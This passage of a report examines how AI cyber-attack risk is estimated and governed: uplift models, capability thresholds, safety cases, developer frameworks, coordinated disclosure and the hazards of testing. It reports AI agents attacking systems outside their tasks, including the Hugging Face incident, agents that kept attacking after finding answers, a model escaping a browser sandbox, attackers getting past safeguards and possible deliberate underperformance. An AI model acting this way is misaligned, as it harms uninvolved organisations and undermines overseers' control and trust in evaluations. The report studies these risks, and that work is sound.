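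The simulated experts gave a reason for those decreases, which was that unreliable AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But the team found a second cause in the statistics. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the team calculates the average as:

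average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely value is 10 and the range runs from 0 to 100, the average is about 23. If the range narrows to 5–15, the average falls to 10. The estimated harm falls by more than half, although nobody has changed their view of what AI can do. The same effect could have made some of the increases too small.

Simulated and human experts can be compared only on the ransomware scenario. Their estimates of the chances of success were close, differing by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The humans also estimated a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of uplift, so the finding that seven show an increase depends heavily on how good Claude's answers are.

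### Objections to the model

A figure such as $102 million is more precise than these inputs can support. SaferAI's team agrees that nobody should use its exact numbers for decisions yet. It defends publishing them because specific numbers let experts find out where they disagree, whereas two people who both call a risk "high" may mean quite different things. This is a good defence of the method, since a critic of the ransomware estimate can replace the 40% in the third step and see how the total changes. But being specific doesn't make the total reliable, and it doesn't help a policymaker who reads only the total.

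Errors in the estimates may also be linked. Suppose AI is equally likely to double the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the success rate all at once, or to change none of them. Each factor rises by 50% on average, and multiplying the averages gives 3.4 times the original harm. But the true average is 4.5 times, because harm is either eight times as high or unchanged. The team reduces this problem by taking all the values in a run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates stay together. The simulation still leaves out connections that each expert would expect between the factors, such as a profitable attack attracting more gangs. Five roles played by one language model are also likely to share mistakes that five people would not.

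Benchmarks that were difficult in 2025 are also becoming too easy to measure further progress. The team chose *Cybench* partly because models at the time were far from completing it, but Mythos Preview has since come close to the maximum score. Once a model can solve the hardest task in the study, further improvement doesn't change the estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range, for example, would not change it. The team can add harder tests, but each one requires another round of expert estimates.

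The model's most serious omission is defence, because it estimates in detail how attackers would use AI but assumes that defenders do nothing new. SaferAI's team argues that attackers will probably adopt AI faster, and says defensive gains could be added to the model later. A temporary lead for attackers is plausible, but it would justify assuming small gains for defenders in the first year, not zero. Companies were already using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software in April 2026.

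The model also assumes that attackers can use AI without safeguards, because determined users can often get around them. The team suggests multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If that chance were 50%, the estimated added harm would be about half as large. Leaving out defences and safeguards makes the estimates too high, while relying on old benchmark results makes them too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

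### A different model, for computer worms

Modellers can start from a dangerous skill, which avoids having to guess what a benchmark score means. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, does this for worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. It examines data-destroying worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya and identifies one main bottleneck, developing "elite exploits". These break into widely used software without any action by the user and give the attacker extensive control.

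GovAI then asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to suppose that this skill was widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimates rose: the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and total damage from such worms increased two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

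This approach lets evaluators test directly whether a model can develop such exploits. It also handles rare disasters better. SaferAI's team acknowledges that experts find it hard to include extreme events in an average, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of damage above a certain amount. GovAI asked for this probability. But its figures are conditional, so they don't include the chance that a model will provide the skill or that many attackers will get hold of it. They still depend on a small group's judgement of what attackers would do.

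### Comparing the estimates with real misuse

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends that modellers update experts' estimates with observations of real events. The most detailed public observations come from AI developers, who can see what people ask their models to do.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. The second case looks like capability uplift, but it doesn't show whether the seller could have bought or copied similar software, or how much damage the buyers did.

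In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government bodies, and automated 80–90% of the intrusion work. Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* quotes Anthropic's claim that the AI gained access to "confirmed high-value targets".

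This is some evidence against SaferAI's espionage scenario, in which AI made elite state hackers slightly less effective, because a state-sponsored group evidently considered AI useful enough to run most of a campaign with it. But one case can't refute the estimate. SaferAI modelled a top-priority operation against a large weapons maker, and GTG-1002 may have been a less capable group with easier targets. The 80–90% figure is also the share of the work done by AI, not a success rate. The group might have done better with human hackers alone. Or it might have broken into just as many organisations, but more slowly and at greater expense, in which case AI provided throughput uplift.

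Later reports cover many more cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) presents the analysis of 832 banned accounts mentioned earlier, which covers March 2025 to March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's estimate that weaponization is the most expensive stage of an attack. But the share may be high only because Anthropic can recognise malware more easily than a polite email written for a fraudster.

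Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and an operation in which a group of Chinese undergraduates produced exploits. CyberScoop also reports the claim that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases may show individuals doing work that used to require a team, but state hackers have AI too. To show that the advantage has gone, Anthropic would have to compare how often state hackers and lone criminals succeed against similar targets.

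Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, and its interests could affect the choice in either direction. Dramatic cases make its models look powerful and its investigators effective, but they also show that criminals got past its safeguards. The company says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse. WDBO, an American broadcaster, notes that Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public that autumn.

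### Why detected cases don't give a rate

Detected cases prove that misuse occurs, but the number detected depends on how well investigators look. Suppose a developer finds 20 AI-assisted break-ins in a year. The real number is 200 if it detects one in ten, and 1,000 if it detects one in fifty. If it finds 40 the next year, misuse may have doubled, or investigators may have become twice as good at finding it. Like Google's records of misuse, the count also leaves out attackers who use other models.

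The same problem limits how well modellers can update their risk models. If they observe 20 cases, they have reason to favour an estimate of 200 attacks over one of 1,000 only if they know something about the detection rate, because 20 cases could be 10% of 200 attacks or 2% of 1,000.

Uplift is even harder to estimate from detected cases, because investigators can't see what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Developers also interrupt many of the operations they discover, so they may never learn whether an attack would have worked.

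Developers could estimate how common misuse is on their own services by thoroughly investigating a random sample of accounts, instead of only those that triggered an alarm. The sample would have to be large. If one in 10,000 accounts were used for cyberattacks, 100,000 accounts would include only about ten such accounts, and investigators would still have to recognise them. Researchers could also estimate uplift by tracking criminal groups whose success rates were known before they adopted AI, and comparing them with similar groups that hadn't adopted it.

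## Thresholds that decide when a result counts as dangerous

A developer has to decide how to release a model before anyone can count the attacks it contributes to, and forecasts of harm are too uncertain to base that decision on. Several large developers therefore set capability thresholds. They describe in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous, test whether a new model has them, and promise stronger protections if it does.

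### From a harm scenario to a decision

Suppose a developer fears that criminals could use its next model to cut off a town's water supply. It might take six steps:

1. Harm scenario: a gang with ordinary skills breaks into a water company and shuts down its pumps.
2. Capability threshold: the developer decides that a model is dangerous if it lets such a gang work as effectively as a highly skilled one.
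3. Proxies: nobody can let a model attack a real water company, so the developer picks tasks it can test, such as 40 CTFs and a simulated network.
4. Warning level: it picks a lower score at which it will start preparing protections and testing more often.
5. Expert judgement: specialists study the scores, the transcripts and any outside evidence, and decide whether the model has reached the threshold.
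6. Protections: if it has, the developer limits access, monitors use and guards the model's files more closely.

Only the third step produces a score, so two AI companies could get the same score and make opposite decisions because they were considering different attacks, or because their experts disagreed about how well the proxies represent a real water company.

The warning level has to leave enough time to act. If capability grows at a steady rate, the developer can calculate it as follows:

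warning level = dangerous level / 2^((time between tests + time to prepare) / doubling time)

Suppose that a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous, the developer tests every three months, and new protections take six months to build. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, the developer should start preparing when it reaches about 10.6 hours. If it doubles every 2.9 months, the developer should start at about 4.7 hours. Both figures assume steady progress, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend. A developer that allows for similar jumps would set the level lower still.

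Google DeepMind uses an early-warning level so that it can prepare without claiming that a model is already dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro passed this level without reaching the main threshold.

### Why failing an easy test can prove more than passing it

Proxy tasks are usually easier than the attacks they represent, so failing one is stronger evidence than passing one. A model that can't exploit a simple flaw in a small program almost certainly can't take over a water company by exploiting harder ones, but a model that succeeds may still lack most of the other skills the attack requires.

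A model's failure on a test supports the conclusion that it can't carry out the full attack only if the attack requires the tested skill and the evaluators got the model's best performance. If they stopped the model after 2 million tokens when it needed 50 million, its failure is very little evidence that it lacks the skill.

Developers can use such failures to make an "inability argument", which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. This is one kind of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965.

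Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They break one broad claim into narrower ones until they reach claims that a test can support. A simplified version of their example runs like this:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It adds no such risk through familiar kinds of attack, and the developer would notice new kinds and respond in time.
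3. Among the familiar kinds, it can't raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as power grids.
4. If it could, it would also help the non-expert reach an apprentice's score on two sets of CTFs, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
5. In the tests, nobody at the lower level reached that score with the model's help, and the evaluators made a proper effort to get the best from the model.

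Suppose technical non-experts with a search engine solve 15 of 100 challenges and apprentices solve 45. If non-experts with the model solve 35, the model has helped them a lot, but the fifth claim still holds because they remain below the apprentices. If they solve 50, the developer can no longer make that claim, though it still wouldn't know whether those people could attack a power grid.

The word "unacceptable" in the first claim is deliberately vague. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit because they thought that nobody could reliably measure risk against a numerical one, and that a number would make the methods look more rigorous than they are. A year later, SaferAI's team published ransomware estimates with ranges spanning a factor of about 200, which suggests that Goemans and colleagues were right to be cautious.

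Evaluators can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so these need different evidence. For them, Goemans and colleagues require monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They point out that harm could spread faster than the developer can respond and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. The emergency plan also can't work for an open-weight model.

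Goemans and colleagues want developers to write down the weaknesses in their safety arguments, which they call "defeaters". A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model happens to be bad at. A state might train the model further on a private collection of software flaws, which outside evaluators couldn't imitate. A model might also underperform on purpose. Goemans and colleagues considered that very unlikely in 2024, and they suggest training the model on examples of solved tasks as a partial check. How hard evaluators need to work to draw out a model's abilities depends on the attacker. Modest effort may be enough for a scenario about novices, but one about a state requires the best tools, instructions and additional training that evaluators can provide.

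An inability argument can go out of date. One based on RAND's trial with chatbots would have done so when an agent solved the same challenges. Goemans and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they recommended testing agents separately from chatbots. They reasoned that someone with technical skills could build an agent that achieves more than a person following a chatbot's advice.

Their shortcut of testing the "easiest" scenarios is less convincing. They reason that a model that can't enable basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. But a model that gives one brilliant idea among nine bad ones could save a specialist weeks, even if it is useless to a novice who can't tell which idea is good. AISI also found that models solved some of the longest expert tasks but failed shorter ones, which is another reason to test hard scenarios as well as easy ones.

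The template also doesn't account for throughput uplift. A gang of apprentices that attacks 2,000 companies instead of 20 is still in the apprentice tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that they treat each claim as simply true or false, although real evidence leaves some doubt. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 60% sure that all ten are true.

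Once a model passes tests for a dangerous capability, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that capability. The developer has to argue instead that safeguards would stop people from using the capability, or that the model would reliably decline to use it. A safety case built on those claims needs much more evidence about the safeguards.

### What four developers promise

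The table summarises the cyber thresholds in four companies' policies, as they stood in 2025:

| Developer and level | The model's capability | Help to people or autonomous action | Baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Mostly autonomous | Existing bottlenecks, with no fixed date | Safeguards before release |
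| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Autonomous | None | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 (September 2025) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Help to people | The harm expected without the model | A review of the safety case before release |
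| Anthropic (May 2025) | No fixed threshold; sophisticated, destructive attacks are a capability to investigate | Both | None | Tests, and possibly limited access |
| Meta, High (February 2025) | Gives significant uplift towards a catastrophic attack without making it possible | Both | What attackers can do without the model | No release |
| Meta, Critical (February 2025) | "Uniquely" enables such an attack | Both | What attackers can do by other means | Development stops |

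Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since published newer versions, so the table shows how the approaches differed and isn't a guide to current rules. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still used the same two conditions for Critical on 1 September, and it still used the labels High and Critical in November.

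Meta gives two examples of catastrophic cyberattacks on companies and software, both similar to OpenAI's thresholds. One is the automated takeover of a corporate network protected according to best practices. The other is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them. Meta's framework also covers large-scale fraud, which needs little hacking skill and is largely outside OpenAI's cyber threshold.

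Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm attackers would cause with the model's help. This makes it the closest to uplift as defined at the start, but also the hardest to test. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on what the model can do by itself, which a range or a test using unplanted flaws can measure more directly.

The disadvantage of OpenAI's approach is that a model could do great damage before it can work alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes the High level for this, calling its wording vague and noting that AI might boost human hackers enormously before it automates their work. If a model helped a state hacking unit find flaws five times as fast, that would be serious even if the model got stuck whenever it worked alone. The High threshold also mentions "bottlenecks", which could cover this case, but a reader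 who looks only at "automating" would miss that.

The same commentary presents misuse of models that a company runs on its own servers as a fairly minor concern, on the grounds that small-scale misuse should become visible before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for fraud or ransomware but weaker for a stealthy intruder, who may use the model for months before anyone notices the attack.

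OpenAI also restricts which capabilities the framework covers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring dangers to be measurable is practical because a developer can't enforce a threshold it can't test, but it could exclude a real danger that nobody has built a good test for yet.

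A company can restrict a model that has not crossed a formal threshold, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave only selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But a threshold lets outsiders check whether the company kept its promise, while with case-by-case decisions they can only judge whether each decision was sensible.

### How OpenAI's rating rose from High to Critical

OpenAI began preparing before any model reached its High threshold for cybersecurity. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

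On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. What Goemans and colleagues call the inability argument had failed. This is the right way to treat a proxy that a model nearly completes, because applying safeguards by mistake would cause some unnecessary refusals, while omitting them by mistake could put a dangerous tool in public hands.

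Six months later, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the next level up, Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, then unreleased. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments. The announcement gave no scores, so outsiders couldn't check the judgement. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning for risky actions.

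On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as "preliminary". The company designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, and this time it published some of its reasons:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test built from known flaws in V8.
- OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen solutions to these flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.
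- During the second test, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an attack.
- In assessments led by experts, it took over a hardened browser and broke out of its sandbox when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

Even a perfect score on ExploitBench would not have met the Critical threshold, because the test supplies the flaws and the threshold requires a model to find them. The two zero-days are better evidence, and they largely resolve the concern about leaked solutions, since the model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had published. The browser and operating system results are the strongest evidence, because each required using several flaws in software that its makers had worked hard to protect.

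Even so, the published evidence doesn't establish every part of the first condition. It covers a few systems, while the condition requires "many". The model must also work without human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't say in its post how much the experts guided it. The company may have had more evidence than it published, but it had to withhold details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet, so readers have to take its word.

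OpenAI's evidence was mostly about the first condition. Outside tests were more informative about the second, which concerns whole attacks on hardened targets by a model given only a broad goal. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular found that average success rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, a larger gain than on FrontierCyber in percentage points but a smaller one as a ratio. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios.

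AISI's December result is the clearest evidence yet on the second condition, because the Astra models did original research to reach their goal in Zero Energy. The Romanian outlet cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that this behaviour supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, failed every time, which also fits the ratings. But the Astra models succeeded in one network where nobody responded to alarms, so the result supports the Critical rating but doesn't prove it. The result also came three months after the rating decision, so it could only serve as a later check.

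OpenAI could still release a model after designating it as Critical. The company concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and made Astra available, at first limiting advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The judgement that safeguards are sufficient is at least as important as the Critical designation, and it has no clear test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the 2025 text for not making clear what level of assurance would suffice. Even a high refusal rate may not be enough, because an attacker who can try a hundred phrasings only needs one to work.

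OpenAI also had to consider harm from a model acting without permission, even if no user wanted an attack. It built traps from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement under OpenAI's conditions, but AISI later observed unsanctioned attacks by Astra in simulations that AISI ran with the cyber classifiers off.

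OpenAI kept adding protections after the release. On 18 November it published separate measures for research, internal use and public release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Training runs without an internet connection, monitoring stops the work automatically if a model gets online, and researchers can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Such measures matter for a Critical model because it is dangerous during development, before the company has decided whether to sell it.

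Google DeepMind found in February 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the company's critical level for cyberattacks, but this result can't be compared directly with Astra's designation. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven months before that designation, and the two companies' thresholds use different criteria. A model that finds zero-days by itself could meet OpenAI's first condition even if Google DeepMind's experts doubted that attackers would cause severe additional harm with it. Only tests of both companies' models under the same conditions could show which is more dangerous.

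### "Hardened", "many" and "severe" in borderline cases

A threshold is useful only if two careful people would usually apply it in the same way, and the word "hardened" makes this difficult. AISI described the Zero Energy network as hardened. The network had strong technical protections, though some were switched off or out of date, and it had no security team. Someone who thinks hardening means technical settings might accept AISI's description, but someone who thinks it also includes people watching for intruders would not.

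Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Both statements can be true if "fully hardened" is a stricter standard than "hardened". OpenAI's High threshold uses a third term, "reasonably hardened", so a model's rating can depend on which standard the evaluator applies. A list of required protections would be clearer. For example, a developer could define a hardened company network as one with current updates, no known misconfigurations and a security team that responds within an hour.

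The threshold refers to "many" systems, so whether a model meets it depends on what evaluators count as a system. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to vetted customers and rated it Critical. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model helped researchers write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them (62%) had been unknown. Researchers also used it to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox. All these flaws are in only two products. A single Linux flaw could meet the requirement if each computer running Linux counts as a system, but even a thousand wouldn't if each product counts only once.

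The Linux example also shows why "without human intervention" needs a definition. OpenAI says the model helped develop the exploits, which could mean that a person only started the model and read the result, or that specialists worked with it for weeks. An evaluator could record how many times a person intervened and what kind of help they gave.

"Severe" is easier to define, but the definition can exclude very damaging attacks. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In its study of computer worms, GovAI asked about attacks that cause at least $10 billion of damage. One such worm would be a historic disaster, but it would fall well below OpenAI's threshold. Ten in a year might not, so whether the harm counts as severe can depend on whether the company considers a single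 attack or a year's total.

The Critical threshold refers to zero-days "of all severity levels", where "severity" also has a technical meaning, the rating from low to critical that security researchers give individual flaws. Read literally, the threshold would exclude a model that found only the worst flaws, because it had missed the minor ones. It would be unreasonable for a company to insist on this, but more careful wording would require only flaws above a stated level.

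Experts can apply a vaguely worded threshold to new evidence, while a precise rule can fail to cover a dangerous model that nobody foresaw. But a company under pressure to release a model can also interpret vague wording in its own favor. It could limit that freedom by writing down, before testing the model, several borderline cases and how it would classify them.

### Should a threshold count what is already available?

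The hardest dispute is about marginal risk, the harm a model would add beyond what attackers can do with models they already have. Counting only this harm avoids pointless limits on a new model, but each release then raises the baseline for the next one.

According to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), OpenAI may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions make it less likely that companies will quietly weaken their safeguards to keep up with each other, but they still let the least careful company influence the standard for everyone else.

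Meta's Critical level used an even stronger marginal test, which required that a model "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. A second model that could do the same thing would not meet this condition, so two equally dangerous models released a week apart could get different ratings.

How much protection a limit provides depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in mid-2026. The lower figure comes from single-skill tasks. On simulated networks the gap was about seven months, though AISI considers this result weaker because it comes from fewer scenarios. The tests also couldn't show whether a model failed because it lacked cyber skill or because it couldn't keep up a long plan.

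In 2025, AISI estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months. It warns that its newer estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Suppose Astra without safeguards would enable 30 additional attacks a month, and the safeguards prevent all of them. If a comparable open model appeared four to seven months later, the safeguards would have prevented 120 to 210 attacks by then. After that, attackers could use the open model, so the safeguards would prevent few attacks. The delay would still be worthwhile, because defenders could spend those months using the closed model to find and repair flaws. AISI makes the same argument and describes the gap as time to prepare.

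The lag is also a reason to look closely at open-weight releases. An open-weight model can add a lot of risk even if closed models have been equally capable for months, because most attackers can use those models only with refusals, monitoring and the chance of losing their accounts. The open model offers the capability without any of these. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a reverse-engineering task and then did it when asked again, according to The Decoder. The added risk of an open release should therefore be measured against what attackers could actually obtain before it.

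The baseline should also include price. A test run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse than the others, but a criminal could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Against a large number of weak targets, the extra runs might matter more than the success rate on a hard one. A comparison of capability alone would show no marginal risk from such a model.

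Developers could use two baselines for different decisions. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would determine whether a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological weapons uses a fixed baseline of tools available in 2021, but its cyber threshold has no such date. A current baseline would help the developer choose its protections. If an equally good open model were already available, the developer might relax some refusals while still reporting that its own model had crossed the danger threshold.

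Nearly every new model will eventually exceed a fixed baseline, and the label will then no longer distinguish one model from another. Knowing that models exceed the baseline would still be useful, because it would show how far the help available to attackers had grown in total.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Cyber offence is one of four risks that the code requires signatories to assess, and it covers both making attacks easier for less skilled people and making attacks more damaging. Signatories must define risk levels in advance, test in ways that draw out a model's full abilities, usually involve independent evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't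 set a passing score or name a particular cyber range. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the same four categories.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results when they release a new model, but it lets them choose the tests. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A model that helps a human hacker do the same damage falls outside that part of the definition, so the law covers what models can do on their own better than the help they give attackers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

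## Measuring attack skills without helping attackers

To draw out a model's full abilities, as the EU's code of practice asks, evaluators have to build realistic targets, switch off safeguards and let the model attack. These tests can do harm if evaluators publish methods that attackers can use, release tasks that work as training material, expose a model without safeguards, or let a test agent reach real systems. Evaluators can guard against all of these hazards, but the protections make the results harder to check or the tests less realistic.

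### What the protections cost

Suppose a model breaks into a simulated hotel network through a flaw in common booking software. Readers could use a full transcript to check the result, but a thief could also use it to attack real hotels. Evaluators therefore often publish only a summary with the goal, the success rate and the cost. This keeps the method private but makes mistakes harder to find. When Google DeepMind's summary gave 12 solved challenges instead of 11, readers could find the error only because the same paper included a table of successes.

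Publishing the tasks is also risky because anyone with an open-weight model could use them to train it to be a better attacker. A cyber task consists of a target and a program that checks whether the attack worked. Developers need the same two things for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards its successes. But if evaluators withhold the tasks, other researchers can't repeat the test or find faulty tasks.

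A model without safeguards would be useful to criminals, so developers let only a few organisations test one. AISI can switch off the developers' misuse filters because it is a "trusted testing partner", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A university researcher would usually have to test the public version, which scores lower because it refuses some requests. With so few evaluators, it is less likely that someone will repeat a test and get a different result.

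Removing safeguards can also make a model more likely to attack systems it shouldn't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model tries to break into the surrounding computer systems during a cyber evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

Evaluators can protect outsiders by cutting the test network off from the internet. But real attackers use the internet to download tools and read about the software they are attacking. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls controlled internet access "at times critical" for realistic tests. Evaluators can put copies of tools and manuals on an offline network, but they have to guess in advance what the agent will need.

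### Public benchmarks and private suites

Most of these trade-offs depend on whether a test is public:

| | Public benchmark | Private suite |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | Anyone with the model can do it | Only the owner and invited reviewers can |
| Finding faulty tasks | Many people can look | A few reviewers have to notice |
| Training a model to attack | Anyone can use the tasks | Outsiders can't, unless the tasks leak |
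| Leaked solutions | Likely to spread over time | Less likely |
| Building costs | Researchers can share one test | Each evaluator may need its own |

Publishing the scoring rules can also change what agents do during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while working on ExploitGym, the test with 898 real flaws. Some of the agents had found the ExploitGym paper and its public code. The code made the correct answers easy to work out without solving the tasks, but the paper also described a check that the solver had used the intended flaw. Because of this check, agents in many cases kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the extra attacks couldn't have improved their scores.

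A private test would have given the agents less to find, but some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, and secrecy wouldn't have fixed that. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Private suites take a lot of work to build and may not stay difficult for long. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post. AISI plans to test other companies' models on it, so publishing the solutions now would spoil those tests. It could publish more after retiring the range. The main remaining risk would then be that attackers learn from the methods.

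Developers can also combine public and private tests, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on the public ExploitBench and then on a private set of newer flaws. Outsiders can compare Astra's ExploitBench score with those of other models, but they can't repeat the private test without OpenAI's help.

### What happens when a test finds a zero-day

When a model finds a zero-day during a test, evaluators usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure:

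1. The evaluators confirm that the flaw is real and limit the details to the people who need them.
2. They report it privately to the maintainer, the company or volunteers responsible for the software.
3. The maintainer writes a repair and releases it, while the evaluators keep the details secret.
4. The evaluators publish the details after users have had time to install the repair.

Users need this time because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maintainer changed. But a long delay is also risky. If an evaluator's model can find a flaw, another company's model may find it too, and users who don't know about it can't take precautions.

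In Irregular's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, the model found a flaw in a widely used open-source database system and wrote a working attack. Irregular confirmed the flaw in several versions of the software, including the newest at the time. The company says it is reporting all the zero-days from the test to the organisations responsible. It describes them only in general terms because some may still be present in systems in use.

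This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't yet verify the flaw or how it was handled. Irregular doesn't name the database, give the date of its report, or say whether the maintainer has released a fix. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's account of the two zero-days that Astra found in its private test. On 1 September the company was still reporting them.

Maintainers also need enough time and people to fix the flaws. At one fix a day, the Linux kernel's maintainers would need about 19 months to fix the 588 previously unknown flaws that researchers exploited with GPT-6 Cyber. Evaluators can help by sending a proposed fix with each report, though maintainers still have to check it.

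### Tests that reached real systems

In several tests in 2026, AI agents attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The dates below are those of the attacks where the companies have published them:

| Date | Models and tester | Affected parties | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
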